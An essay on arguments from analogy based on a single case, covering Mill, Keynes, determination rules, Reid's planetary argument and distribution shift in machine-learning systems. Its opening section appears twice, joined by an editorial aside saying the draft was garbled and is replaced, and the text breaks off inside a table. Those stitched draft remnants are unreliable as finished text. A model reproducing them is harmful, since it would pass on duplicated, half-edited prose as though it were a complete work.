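# Reasoning by Analogy from One Known Case When Conditions Change

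## The form of an argument from one case, and what distribution shift means

An argument from analogy starts with one case already examined and concludes that a second case, which resembles it, also shares some further property with it. Pharmacologists argue this way from animals to people, and judges from an old dispute to a new one. In *A System of Logic* (1843), book III, chapter 3, the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked, "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", when in other cases a great many instances, without one known exception, count for so little?

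Mill contrasted experiments in chemistry with observations of crows. When a chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties, other chemists expect every sample to behave the same way, based on one experiment. They repeat the experiment only if they doubt that the chemist did it properly. But even if every crow on record were black, Mill thought, people would still believe one reliable witness who had caught and examined a grey crow in some half-explored region.

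So the number of instances cannot be all that matters. Mill's partial answer, in his next chapter, is that experience with other kinds of thing shows which regularities to trust. Animals vary a good deal in colour but hardly at all in the plan of their anatomy, so before any European had seen a black swan, a report of one was easier to believe than a report of men with their heads below their shoulders. This answer works when somebody has experience of neighbouring kinds, but it helps much less with a kind of thing so new that nobody can tell how much its members vary.

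### The schema and its two steps

Some terms will be useful. The *source case* is the one already examined, the *target case* is the one in question, and the *projected property* is what the arguer carries over from source to target. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), wanted a computer program to draw conclusions by analogy only when it should, and they wrote the argument out like this:

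- The source S has P and also has Q.
- The target T has P.
- Therefore T has Q.

Here P stands for whatever the two cases share and Q for the projected property. The argument's premises can be true while its conclusion is false, so it is not deductively valid. Davies and Russell show this with two cars of the same year, model and engine, one belonging to John and one to Bob. John's car is worth about $3,500, so Bob's probably is too. John's car is also red, but we can't infer the colour of Bob's from that. Both inferences have true premises and rely on the same shared features, so whatever makes the inference about price a good one must come from outside the premises.

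The argument can be split into two steps. The first generalises from the source: S has P and Q, so everything with P has Q. The second applies the generalisation to the target: T has P, so T has Q. Only the first step is risky, because the second is ordinary deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that Aristotle already had this structure. His example is an argument that Athens should not fight Thebes. The Thebans' war against the Phocians was a war between neighbours, and it harmed the Thebans. So war between neighbours is an evil, and a war between Athens and Thebes, who are also neighbours, would be an evil too.

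Davies and Russell think the split does not reduce the problem of analogy to the familiar problem of generalising from samples. They argue, it seems correctly, that the usual tests for generalisations cannot tell good projections from bad ones when there is only one sample.

The draft above breaks off at a garbled sentence. The complete section below replaces it.

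## The form of an argument from one case, and what distribution shift means

An argument from analogy starts with one case that somebody has already examined. A second case resembles it, so the arguer concludes that the second also has some further property of the first. Pharmacologists argue this way from animals to people, and judges from an old dispute to a new one. In *A System of Logic* (1843), book III, chapter 3, the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked what could make such a conclusion reasonable: "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", when in others a great many instances, with no known exception, give so little support?

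In Mill's first example, a chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties, and other chemists expect every sample to behave the same way on the strength of one experiment. They would repeat the experiment only if they doubted that the chemist had done it properly. In his second, every crow on record is black, yet people would still believe one reliable witness who had caught and examined a grey crow in some half-explored region.

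So the strength of the argument cannot depend only on the number of instances. Mill gave part of the answer in his next chapter, where he argued that experience with other kinds of thing shows which regularities to trust. Animals vary a good deal in colour but hardly at all in the plan of their anatomy, so before any European had seen a black swan, a report of one was easier to believe than a report of men with their heads below their shoulders. This answer helps when somebody has experience of similar kinds, but much less when a kind of thing is so new that nobody can tell how much its members vary.

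### The schema and its two steps

Some terms will be useful. The *source case* is the one already examined, the *target case* is the one in question, and the *projected property* is what the arguer carries over from source to target. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), wanted a computer program to draw conclusions by analogy only when it should, and they wrote the argument out like this:

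- The source S has P and also has Q.
- The target T has P.
- Therefore T has Q.

Here P stands for whatever the two cases share and Q for the projected property. The argument is not deductively valid, because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. Davies and Russell show this with two cars of the same year, model and engine, one belonging to John and one to Bob. John's car is worth about $3,500, so Bob's probably is too. John's car is also red, but it doesn't follow that Bob's is. Both arguments have true premises and use the same shared features, so whatever makes the inference about price a good one must come from outside the premises.

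The argument has two steps. The first infers from the source S, which has P and Q, that everything with P has Q. The second applies this generalisation to the target T, which has P, and concludes that T has Q. The second step is ordinary deduction, so only the first is risky. Aristotle already used this structure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. His example is an argument that Athens should not fight Thebes. The Thebans' war against their neighbours, the Phocians, harmed the Thebans, so war between neighbours is an evil. Athens and Thebes are neighbours, so a war between them would be an evil too.

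Davies and Russell argue that the split does not reduce analogy to the familiar problem of generalising from samples. Suppose a birdwatcher has looked closely at one red robin. Its legs are longer than its beak, and its beak has a scratch. She can reasonably expect the next robin to have long legs but not a scratch. Yet she has seen one instance of each property and no counterexample to either, and the two birds are equally similar whichever property she has in mind. Neither the number of instances nor the degree of similarity explains why only the first projection is reasonable. It is reasonable because a bird's species strongly affects its proportions but has no bearing on its scratches. Davies and Russell put this kind of knowledge into an extra premise, a determination rule, under which cases alike in certain variables are also alike in the projected property.

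The first step also claims more than the arguer needs. A single red robin with a beak longer than its legs would refute "all red robins have legs longer than their beaks", but it would barely change what we expect of the next one. John Maynard Keynes suggested in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that we should conclude that any given instance probably has the property, rather than that all instances probably do.

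### Similarities, differences and the ones in doubt

Keynes called the known similarities between source and target the *positive analogy*, and the known differences the *negative analogy*. A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows both. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done before, so he guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects.

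| | Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target) | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical structure | the morphine molecule | a similar molecule | positive analogy |
| Tail of a dosed mouse | curves into an S | curves into an S | positive analogy |
| Origin | opium poppy | laboratory synthesis | negative analogy |
| Relief of pain | yes | unknown in 1934 | projected property |

Some rows matter more than others. The tail mattered a great deal because no other drug had produced that effect, while the origin hardly mattered because a molecule acts the same way whether it comes from a plant or a flask. A pharmacologist knows this, but not from the table. She needs to know the *relevant variables*, the features whose values make a difference to the projected property.

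Someone reasoning from one case often knows only some of the features that a property depends on. *A Treatise on Probability* deals with this by sorting an object's known features into three groups: those we can dismiss as irrelevant, those we know go with the property, and those whose relevance is in doubt. The larger the third group, the weaker the analogy, because one of the doubtful features may be necessary for the property. Ignorance therefore weakens the argument even when every comparison so far has supported it.

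A *similarity rule* would state in advance the respects in which source and target must agree before anyone may project the property from one to the other. People do write such rules for particular subjects, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has produced an acceptable general one.

### Worth testing, or safe to rely on

Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed Schaumann's guess that meperidine relieves pain. The analogy gave him enough reason to run those tests, but prescribing the drug required much stronger evidence.

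The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies meant to show that a hypothesis deserves investigation from those meant to show that it is probable to some degree. Benjamin Franklin's argument of 1749 falls somewhere between the two. He listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attract the fluid, so he asked whether they would probably attract lightning too, and added, "Let the experiment be made."

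Whether a hypothesis is worth testing depends on the resources the test requires and how valuable success would be. A drug with a one in fifty chance of relieving pain may well be worth testing on mice for a week, but those odds don't justify giving it to a patient after surgery. An analogy *licenses* a projection, in the sense needed to rely on it, only if it gives good reason to believe the conclusion, and that requires an argument that the conclusion is probable.

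An analogy can support a prediction even between things that look nothing alike, if we know which similarities matter. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by building a system of pipes and measuring the water that runs through it. They can do this because they know that the equations for twisting a solid and for the flow of an ideal fluid have the same mathematical form. Within the limits of that idealisation, a measurement in the pipes gives the corresponding value in the structure.

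### Learned systems and changed conditions

A learned system is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. An engineer collects inputs and pairs each one with its right answer, called a label. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The engineer then tests the program on examples kept out of the fitting. If it scores well, people use it on new inputs whose answers nobody knows yet.

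That last step is an argument from one case. The source is the program under test conditions, the target is the same program in use, and the projected property is its accuracy. There may be millions of examples, but a million photographs from one camera in one town are something like a single instance as evidence about what will happen elsewhere. Mill's evidence about crows had the same weakness, because all the crows came from the explored regions.

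The projection can fail badly. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, notes that models may do very well on their training data and "fail utterly" in use, and that a *distribution shift* can be the cause. Write x for an input and y for its label. A distribution shift is any difference between source and target in Pr(x, y), the probability of meeting a given input together with a given label. This probability is the product of two parts:

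Pr(x, y) = Pr(x) × Pr(y | x)

The first part is how often each input turns up. The second is how likely each label is, given the input. Either can change.

Suppose a packing house fits a sorting machine to apples from orchard A. The machine detects only colour, and the fitted rule sends red apples to the ripe crate and green ones to the unripe crate. The packing house then uses the machine on apples from orchards B and C.

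| Out of 100 apples | Orchard A (source) | Orchard B | Orchard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and ripe | 76 | 19 | 76 |
| Red and unripe | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green and ripe | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Green and unripe | 14 | 56 | 2 |
| Sorted correctly | 90 | 75 | 78 |

Out of every 100 apples, 76 are red and ripe at orchard A and 19 are at orchard B. That difference alone is enough to count as a distribution shift.

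Orchard B is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change in frequency while the relation of input to label stays the same. The share of red apples falls from 80% to 20%, but in both orchards 95% of red apples and 30% of green apples are ripe. The rule is still the best possible from colour alone. Its accuracy drops because green apples, which were always harder to judge, are now more common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

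Orchard C is a case of *concept shift*, in which the relation between input and label changes. The colours arrive in the same proportions as at orchard A, but 90% of the green apples are now ripe. The rule is wrong about those, and a machine that put every apple in the ripe crate would get 94 right. Concept shift can also affect traffic lights. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a controller that counts the vehicles in each lane. After traffic patterns change, the same count may be followed by quite different traffic over the next few minutes.

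Some writers speak of concept shift only when the input frequencies stay fixed, as at orchard C, while others require only that the relation change. In real shifts, the input frequencies and the relation often both change.

Concept shift is probably the worse of the two for anyone who relies on a projection. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, calls it perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because it changes the relation between input and label, which is what a model tries to estimate. It is also harder to notice. A manager who counts colours will see at once that orchard B is unusual, but she won't notice anything different about orchard C until somebody tastes the apples.

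Under covariate shift, she can correct the projection. The rule is correct for 95% of red apples and 70% of green ones, so with 20 red and 80 green she should expect 19 + 56 = 75 correct. But this calculation assumes that the relation between colour and ripeness has not changed, which she cannot confirm by counting colours. Tasche states that, without target labels, meaningful prediction on the target is not feasible unless one makes some assumption about the nature of the shift. His analysis also assumes that everything in the target had some chance of appearing in the source. He calls this a rather strong assumption, and a crate of yellow apples would violate it.

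Theorists have tried to express the projection from source to target as an inequality. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks to bound a model's error in the target by its error in the source plus a measure of the shift. In the packing house the source error is 10 in 100, so the measure would have to be at least 15 in 100 for orchard B and 12 in 100 for orchard C. Such a bound is a numerical similarity rule. It justifies relying on the model only if someone can establish an upper limit on the shift before using it, and for concept shift that requires labels from the target or knowledge of what produces them.

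The same paper allows the label at each input to be probabilistic, which leaves room for hidden causes. Suppose orchard C grows a different variety that stays green when ripe. If orchard A had grown a few trees of that variety, and the machine had recorded variety as well as colour, the change at orchard C could have been just a covariate shift, with more apples of a kind already in the data. Whether the relation between input and label has changed therefore depends partly on which variables people recorded.

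Three questions therefore apply to any projection from one case:

1. What is the similarity rule? The packing house had none beyond "these are apples too".
2. Who knew the relevant variables? The growers at orchard C surely knew about the variety. The engineer who built the sorter may not have, and the growers had no reason to tell her.
3. What changed between source and target? Schaumann's drug came from a flask and not a poppy, and that made no difference. The apples at orchard C came from another variety of tree, and the sorter put 18 ripe ones in every hundred into the wrong crate.

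## Two cars of the same model: a rule that makes one case enough

Buyers of used cars have a similarity rule, which the packing house lacked, though few buyers would state it. A car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value but not its colour. Davies and Russell use this rule to explain why John's car, a 1982 Mustang, is a guide to the value of Bob's car but not to its colour.

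"Determine" has an exact meaning here. Davies and Russell reached it by asking what extra premise the argument about the cars needs, and they set two requirements for that premise.

### Justification and non-redundancy

The first requirement is *justification*, which means that the conclusion must follow once we add the premise to the facts about the two cars. This is easy to meet with a premise such as "Every 1982 Mustang of this kind is worth about $3,500", but anyone who knew that could value Bob's car without having heard of John's. Aristotle's argument about Athens has the same defect, because once we grant that war between neighbours is an evil, we no longer need the example of the Thebans and the Phocians. The second requirement is therefore *non-redundancy*, which means that the conclusion must not follow from the premise and the facts about the target alone.

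It isn't obvious that one premise could meet both demands, but this one does:

Either every P is Q, or no P is Q.

Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, gives the example of cars leaving San Francisco over the Golden Gate Bridge. A driver may not know whether there is a toll and still be confident that either all the cars pay or none do. If she sees one car pay, she knows she will have to pay too.

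Suppose the source S has both P and Q, and the target T has P. Since S is a P that is Q, it is false that no P is Q. By the premise, every P is then Q, so T has Q and the inference is justified. The source is also non-redundant. Without it, the premise and the fact that T has P could both be true in a world where every P is Q or in a world where no P is Q. T has Q only in the first, so we need the source to determine which world we are in.

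What people know about used cars is more general than a rule about one kind of car at one price. Write F(x) for the six facts about a car x, and G(x) for its value. The rule is then:

For all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

This is the functional form of a determination rule, and it also meets both demands. John's and Bob's cars agree on F, so under the rule they agree on G. John's car is worth $3,500, so Bob's is too. Without John's car, the rule is equally compatible with all such Mustangs selling for $3,500 and with all of them selling for $2,000.

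A person can know this rule without knowing any prices. Davies imagines Bob in that position, unable to calculate what his car is worth until he hears that Sue, who replaces John in this version, has been offered $3,500 for hers as a trade-in. Bob then has a value for his own car and for every other car like it.

No such rule connects the six facts with colour, because a red Mustang and a blue one can match on all six. A different rule could still let us infer one car's colour from the other's. If John and Bob both drove for a taxi company that paints its whole fleet one colour, seeing John's cab would be enough to know the colour of Bob's.

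Determination is weaker than implication, and it can hold better in one direction than in the other. In one of Davies and Russell's many examples, a disease determines its symptoms better than the symptoms determine the disease. They also point out that people often talk this way, as in "What school you attend determines what courses are available." Someone can know that without knowing what any particular school teaches.

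### Jack, Jill and Giuseppe

Davies and Russell built determination rules into a logic programming system, a program that answers questions by combining stored facts and rules. To answer a question by analogy, the program takes five steps:

1. Find a determination rule for the property in question.
2. Look up the target's values for the variables in that rule.
3. Find another case with the same values.
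4. Look up the property in that case.
5. Return it as the answer for the target.

Their example asks for Jack's native language, and the program has these records:

| | Jack (target) | Giuseppe | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | UK | Italy | UK |
| Sex | male | male | female |
| Height | 6 ft | 6 ft | 5 ft 10 in |
| Native language | unknown | Italian | English |

The program also has the rule that nationality determines native language, except for the Swiss. The first step finds this rule and the second finds that Jack is British. The third finds Jill, whose native language is English, so the program returns English for Jack.

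A program that counted similarities would have picked Giuseppe, who matches Jack in sex and height, and concluded that Jack's native language is Italian.

The method also reduces searching. A program with a separate price rule for each of 7,500 car models will try 3,750 rules on average before reaching the right one. Davies and Russell calculate that it needs four steps if it has a single determination rule and one priced example of each model.

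### Marbles, trucks and houses

According to Davies, Nelson Goodman was perhaps the first to take this sort of background knowledge seriously. Goodman called it an *overhypothesis*. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021) retell his example in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*. Somebody empties many bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each bag contains only one colour. The overhypothesis is that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. If she then draws one red marble from an unexamined bag, she has good reason to expect the rest of that bag to be red.

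The marbles help explain where the evidence for a determination rule can come from. Walliser and colleagues consider the premise that either every Chevrolet Silverado costs between $28,000 and $32,000 or none does, and ask how anybody could come to believe it. If someone checks Silverado prices, the first price rules out one half of the premise, and every later one is only evidence for the other half. By the time she has good reason to believe the premise, she already knows what Silverados cost and no longer needs a source case.

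The functional form avoids this problem because evidence for it can come from other models. If Mustang prices fall within one narrow range and Twingo prices within another, that supports the rule for Silverados before anyone has seen a Silverado's price.

Walliser and colleagues complain that Davies and Russell missed this difference, which seems a little harsh. The 1987 paper gives the functional form straight after the either-or form, as the more general knowledge that people use when reasoning about the cars, and the either-or premise about Silverados follows from it. But the criticism is partly fair, because Davies and Russell didn't explain why observations can support one form and not the other.

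Weitzenfeld (1984), in *Valid Reasoning by Analogy*, had already argued that an analogy is a demonstrative argument, one whose conclusion follows with certainty from its premises. On his view, the uncertainty lies in the premise that the two cases have the same structure, though we may have good reasons to believe it. *Taking Analogical Inference Seriously* explains his example of realtors who value one house by comparing it with another. They assume that every factor affecting the value of one house, and the size of its effect, matches a factor affecting the other. If they are right, the two values must match, even if the realtors understand little about how those factors produce a price.

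### Rules with exceptions

Few determination rules are exact. Davies mentions Switzerland, India and Canada as exceptions to the rule about native languages. He therefore defined a statistical version, which he called *uniformity*.

Existing statistics didn't suit him. Some treat the two variables symmetrically, but determination runs in one direction. Others measure how much a variable adds to what people already know, and he wanted a measure that superfluous information would leave unchanged. An obvious candidate was the probability that two randomly chosen individuals match on G, given that they match on F:

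Pr(G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y))

Davies thought this gives the wrong answer when the source belongs to a new kind. In his example, a traveller on a desert island sees a green bird of an unfamiliar species, a "shreeble", and the question is how likely the next shreeble is to be green. She knows ten other species, nine of which are highly uniform in colour. The tenth, the "variabird", comes in many colours, and she has seen far more variabirds than birds of any other species.

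Davies gives no figures, so suppose that she has seen ten birds of each uniform species, whose members all share one colour, and ninety variabirds, ten in each of nine colours. We can then count the pairs of birds of the same species and see how many match in colour.

| | Same-species pairs | Pairs of matching colour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine uniform species | 45 | 45 | 100% |
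| Variabirds | 4,005 | 405 | 10% |
| All ten species together | 4,410 | 810 | 18% |

If the traveller averages over species, she gets (9 × 100% + 10%) / 10 = 91%. If she counts individual pairs, she gets 18%, because about nine in ten of the pairs are variabirds. Davies prefers the average over species. The traveller's question is about a new species, and nine of the ten she knows are uniform. The 18% would be right if she wanted to know how likely two birds of the same species, picked at random from those she has seen, are to match.

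His measure is therefore a weighted average over the p known values of F, which here are the ten species:

U(G | F) = (1/p) × Σ wᵢ × Pr(G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y) = Pᵢ)

The weights wᵢ account for differences in sample quality. They all equal 1 if nothing is known about that quality, as in the calculation above. Davies left open how to set them otherwise.

The 91% depends on the assumption that the shreeble is like a species drawn at random from the traveller's list. But she is more likely to come across a common species than a rare one, and if common species tend to vary more in colour, 91% is too high.

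Davies also wanted to know which variables deserve attention, and determination alone isn't enough to identify them. An American's zip code and the niceness of her neighbours together determine which state she lives in, because the zip code alone does. Even the colour of a man's shirt determines how many steps the Statue of Liberty has, because that number never changes and so is the same whenever the shirt is the same colour. Davies counts F as *relevant* to determining G only if F belongs to some set of variables that determines G but would not do so without F. By this definition, the zip code is relevant, but the neighbours' niceness and the shirt's colour are not.

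In the statistical version, relevance is the difference that knowing F makes to the probability of a match:

R(F, G) = |U(G | F) − Pr(G(x) = G(y))|

Suppose the nine uniform species have the same nine colours as the variabirds, one colour per species. Then there are twenty birds of every colour, and two birds picked at random from all 180 match in colour about 11% of the time. Uniformity is 91%, so the relevance of species to colour is about 0.80.

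### When a constant begins to vary

The Statue of Liberty example suggests a difficulty with applying a determination rule in new conditions. A quantity that stayed constant across the known cases can't make the rule fail among them, even if it matters a lot elsewhere. Davies and Russell did not pursue this, so the derivation below is my own, though it uses only their definition.

Suppose that a car's value G depends on the six facts F and also on H, the time and place of the sale:

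G(x) = g(F(x), H(x))

Suppose also that every known sale took place in one town in 1987, so that H always had the same value, h₀. For any two known cars with F(x) = F(y),

G(x) = g(F(x), h₀) = g(F(y), h₀) = G(y)

So F determines G among the known cases, and the uniformity of value given F is 100%. Suppose a target T agrees with the source on F but is for sale under different conditions, h₁. Its value is g(F(T), h₁). This equals the source's value only if the change from h₀ to h₁ does not affect the value of cars of that kind, and the known sales contain no evidence about whether it does.

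Some invented prices show what can go wrong. Suppose fuel has become much more expensive by 1992. All the cars below were built in 1982 and are in good condition when sold.

| | Sold in 1987 | Sold in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Mustang with a V6 engine | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| Mustang with a four-cylinder engine | $3,000 | $1,800 |

F determines value within each column but not across the two, since a V6 Mustang is worth $3,500 in one and $1,500 in the other. A buyer in 1992 can't correct for this by taking the same percentage off every old price, because the V6 has lost a larger share of its value than the four-cylinder car and is now cheaper. But a single V6 sale from 1992 would be enough, because F still determines value among that year's sales. If prices also differed from town to town, she would need a sale from the right town as well.

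Adding H to the rule repairs it, since F and H together determine G everywhere. But somebody has to know that H belongs there, and Davies's test of relevance can't show this from the 1987 sales. H is the same in all of those sales, so any set of variables that includes H and determines G among them still determines G when H is removed. The test therefore counts H as irrelevant. For the same reason, a researcher who keeps conditions very constant will find that more variables look irrelevant, including some that matter a great deal outside her laboratory.

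Recording the date would turn the concept shift into a covariate shift, as recording the variety would for the apples. That wouldn't help an analyst much, since her data included no sales from 1992.

Davies and Russell do in fact fix the date when they price one of their own cars, a 1973 Dodge van worth $650. They write the property as "ValueIn87". This limits the rule to one year, which is a sensible precaution. But the year is part of the property's name and not one of the variables, so the program can't learn anything about how prices change with time. (The determination rule that replaces it a few lines later has the year 86, which looks like a slip.)

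The same failure can occur when H varies among the known cases but always together with F. Walliser and colleagues point out that immigrants who have changed their nationality are exceptions to the rule that nationality determines mother tongue, and they attribute these exceptions to "hidden factors" missing from the rule. One of these factors is presumably the country where a person grew up. Among people who have never moved, that country always matches their nationality, so nobody looking only at them could tell which of the two matters.

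### Where the rules come from

Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, accepts that a determination rule makes an analogy valid without making the source irrelevant. He objects that people who argue by analogy often have no such rule. Medical researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every attribute that might affect the result, and one of their main aims is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. They cannot reasonably wait for a complete list of relevant variables before they test. Bartha concludes that establishing a determination rule is at least as difficult as justifying the original analogy.

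He must be right in one sense. Given the facts about source and target, the rule entails the conclusion, so the rule can't be more probable than the conclusion. But a rule isn't always hard to establish, because the evidence for it can come from other cases. For example, a dealer who has never sold a Mustang may have seen hundreds of pairs of matching cars sell for matching prices.

Davies and Russell had admitted that they still needed to work out how people or programs could acquire these rules, and they suggested four ways:

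- deduce the rule from other known facts;
- infer it from instances, by measuring how far one set of variables determines another;
- infer it from a collection of specific rules, such as "Italians speak Italian" and "Greeks speak Greek";
- generalise from narrower determination rules.

Davies and Russell called learning from instances "conceptually straightforward, if pragmatically troublesome". Experiments were under way on CYC, a large database of general knowledge, and on programs for forecasting markets and diagnosing faults in machines from the sounds they make. They found the early results very promising but gave no figures.

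They also argued that determination rules are easier to get from experts than full theories are. An engineer can ask an expert, "What are the factors which go into making decisions about Q?", and the expert may answer easily even if she couldn't say how the factors combine. For example, almost everybody knows that nationality usually determines native language, though nobody can predict a language's grammar and vocabulary from facts about the nation that speaks it.

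This answer works well for cars and languages, but less well when an important variable, H, has stayed constant. If H never changed in the instances, the specific rules or the narrower determination rules, anything inferred from them will leave H out. Deduction could supply H, but only for someone who already has a theory in which H matters. An expert who has worked in other towns or other years may well mention H, but otherwise it may never occur to her. Bartha's objection therefore still applies to animal testing, where a new drug's effect may depend on a difference that nobody had reason to notice with earlier drugs.

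Walliser and colleagues reply to Bartha that determination rules help people evaluate an argument even when they don't have such a rule themselves. Anyone who argues from one case relies on a rule of this kind, and a critic can ask how probable it is. In their example, a man whose cat has a tail and is kind concludes that tigers are kind, because they have tails too. His argument relies on a rule that tails determine temperament, which nobody believes.

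They also claim that the conclusion is exactly as probable as the rule, but the rule's probability is only a lower limit on the conclusion's, since Bob's car could be worth $3,500 even if the rule were false. The reply does show an animal researcher what her argument lacks, but she still has to find it.

### Whether the result is still an analogy

Another objection is that Davies and Russell justified a form of deduction rather than analogy. Ippoliti (2008), in *Demonstrative and non-demonstrative reasoning by analogy*, distinguishes total connections, in which P includes everything relevant to Q, from incomplete ones. He argues that an inference from a total connection is sound but is a deduction, so its conclusion goes no further than its premises. An inference from an incomplete connection does go further, but he thinks it is no better justified than one based on mere similarity. *In Defence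 of Analogical Reasoning* tries to refute a similar dilemma about scientific models, which holds that an analogical inference is either logically flawed or can be interpreted in a way that eliminates the analogy.

Ippoliti is probably right that this is not what most people mean by an analogy. *Analogy* (Davies, 1985), the undergraduate thesis in which the theory began, cites the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that we ordinarily claim to argue by analogy, not to know by it. But Bob learned what his car was worth by talking to Sue, whether his inference was an analogy or a deduction. A deductive conclusion can be new to someone who has only just learned one of the premises.

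Ippoliti's claim about incomplete connections seems too strong. Species doesn't fully determine colour among the traveller's birds, yet knowing the species raises the probability of a match from 11% to 91%, provided the new species varies about as much as the old ones. Even similarity may help. Davies and Russell allowed that it can be a successful guide when nobody knows exactly which variables are relevant, and they cited Russell's 1986 analysis in support.

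## From the Earth to other worlds: counting similarities when the relevant ones are unknown

In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that some other planets may have inhabitants. Unlike a used-car buyer, who knows which facts about a car determine its value, Reid did not know which facts about a planet determine whether it could be inhabited.

Reid compared the Earth with Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. They all travel round the Sun, take their light from it and obey the same law of gravitation. Astronomers knew that some of them spin, and so have day and night, and that some have moons to light them at night. Given these similarities, Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets might also be "the habitation of various orders of living creatures" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He claimed only some probability for this conclusion.

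He was wary of such arguments in general. He warned that people tend to think things are more alike than they are, and gave the example of ancient anatomists, who made many mistakes about the human body because they mostly dissected animals. He thought an analogy can make its conclusion quite probable when two things are very similar in their nature and we have reason to think that the same laws govern both. But he also thought that nobody should rely on an analogy where more direct evidence is available, and there was no such evidence about life on Jupiter.

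Nobody has since confirmed life on any of the five planets, but that alone doesn't show that the argument was bad. Its quality depends on how much support the similarities gave in 1785, when nobody knew what a planet needs to have life.

### Mill's proportion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill's rule for cases like this was to weigh known agreements against known differences. If two things agree in nine of the ten properties we have compared, his rule gives a 90% probability that they agree in any other.

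Jupiter has all five of Reid's features, and it differs from the Earth in the two respects he mentions, its distance from the Sun and the length of its year. By Mill's rule, the probability that Jupiter has inhabitants would be 5/7, or 71%.

Mill didn't believe this, and he rejected Reid's conclusion. He applied his rule only where we already know a good deal about both things being compared. A botanist who finds a new plant can use the rule because she knows so much about other plants. An astronomer in 1785 knew too little about Jupiter to use it, since seven features are a tiny sample of what there is to know about the planet.

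The philosopher Susan Stebbing judged Reid's argument less harshly than Mill did. In 1933 she called it "suggestive" because its conclusion is so weak, since Reid says only that the planets *may* have inhabitants. Mill was following the guideline that an analogy is weaker the less we know about the two things, and Stebbing the guideline that it is stronger the less its conclusion claims. Both are sensible, but neither covers cases where the two conflict.

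A bigger sample would not necessarily have helped Reid. In 1956 Roy Harrod gave Mill's rule a more explicit mathematical form, treating the known properties of a thing as balls drawn from an urn, with red balls for the shared properties. If nine of the first ten balls are red, most of the rest probably are too. This works only if the draws are random, which here means that we were no more likely to learn about a shared property than about an unshared one.

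The properties that astronomers compared were not a random sample. A telescope shows where a planet is, how it moves and what orbits it, and Newton's laws guarantee that any two planets will be much alike in those respects. Another fifty facts of this sort would have raised Mill's proportion, but astronomers still would not have known whether Jupiter has solid ground.

### Keynes's limited variety

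Counting similarities makes sense only if a thing's known features are related to its unknown ones. Keynes tried to justify this assumption with a principle about the whole universe, which he called the limitation of independent variety. He proposed that no object is so complex that its qualities fall into infinitely many independent groups.

A much simplified example shows why the limit matters. Suppose the Earth's qualities fall into ten groups, and any planet has either all the qualities in a group or none. Life belongs to one of these groups, and each is equally likely to be the one. If Jupiter shares qualities from three of the groups, there is a 3 in 10 chance that life belongs to one of those three and Jupiter therefore has life. If there were infinitely many equally likely groups, any finite list of similarities would leave that chance at zero.

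With his principle and some further assumptions, Keynes could show that similarities raise the probability of the conclusion if there are no known differences. But the philosopher Mary Hesse found a serious gap, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Once there is a real difference between source and target, similarities do not change the probability in Keynes's system. Since Reid admits that the planets lie at different distances from the Sun, none of his similarities would make his conclusion more probable.

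Hesse later proposed a replacement, the assumption that our probabilities have a built-in bias towards generalising. Like Keynes's principle, it fails to distinguish good analogies from worthless ones. A shared law of gravitation is excellent evidence about the shape of a planet's orbit and very poor evidence about its inhabitants, but both assumptions treat these inferences alike. Keynes's principle also doesn't specify the number of groups. If there were a billion instead of ten, Reid's five similarities would add almost no support.

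### Russell's analysis

Stuart Russell, who later worked out determination rules with Davies, studied how much similarity helps someone who has no such rule. In *Quantitative Analysis of Analogy* (1986), he assumed only that some relevant features are somewhere in the descriptions of the source and target. From this he derived the probability that a source will give the right answer, as a function of its similarity to the target. His predicted curve was close to data that the psychologist Roger Shepard had collected on people and animals in many domains.

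The fit with Shepard's data is evidence that people and animals generalise in this way. It is weaker evidence that they are right to do so, although animals that generalised very badly would presumably not have survived.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the support comes from. Suppose we describe source and target by 20 features, and that 3 of these together determine the projected property. We don't know which 3, so we treat every set of 3 as equally likely. There are 1,140 such sets. If the source matches the target on 18 features, 816 of the sets lie entirely within those 18, so the probability that the source matches on everything relevant is

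816 / 1,140 ≈ 0.72

If the source matches on only 10 features, just 120 of the sets lie within the matching ones, and the probability falls to about 0.11. In general, for n features of which k match and r are relevant,

Pr(match on all relevant features) = C(k, r) / C(n, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The result depends heavily on r:

| Number of relevant features | Source matches on 18 of 20 | Source matches on 10 of 20 |
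|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 24% |
| 3 | 72% | 11% |
| 5 | 55% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 24% | less than 0.001% |

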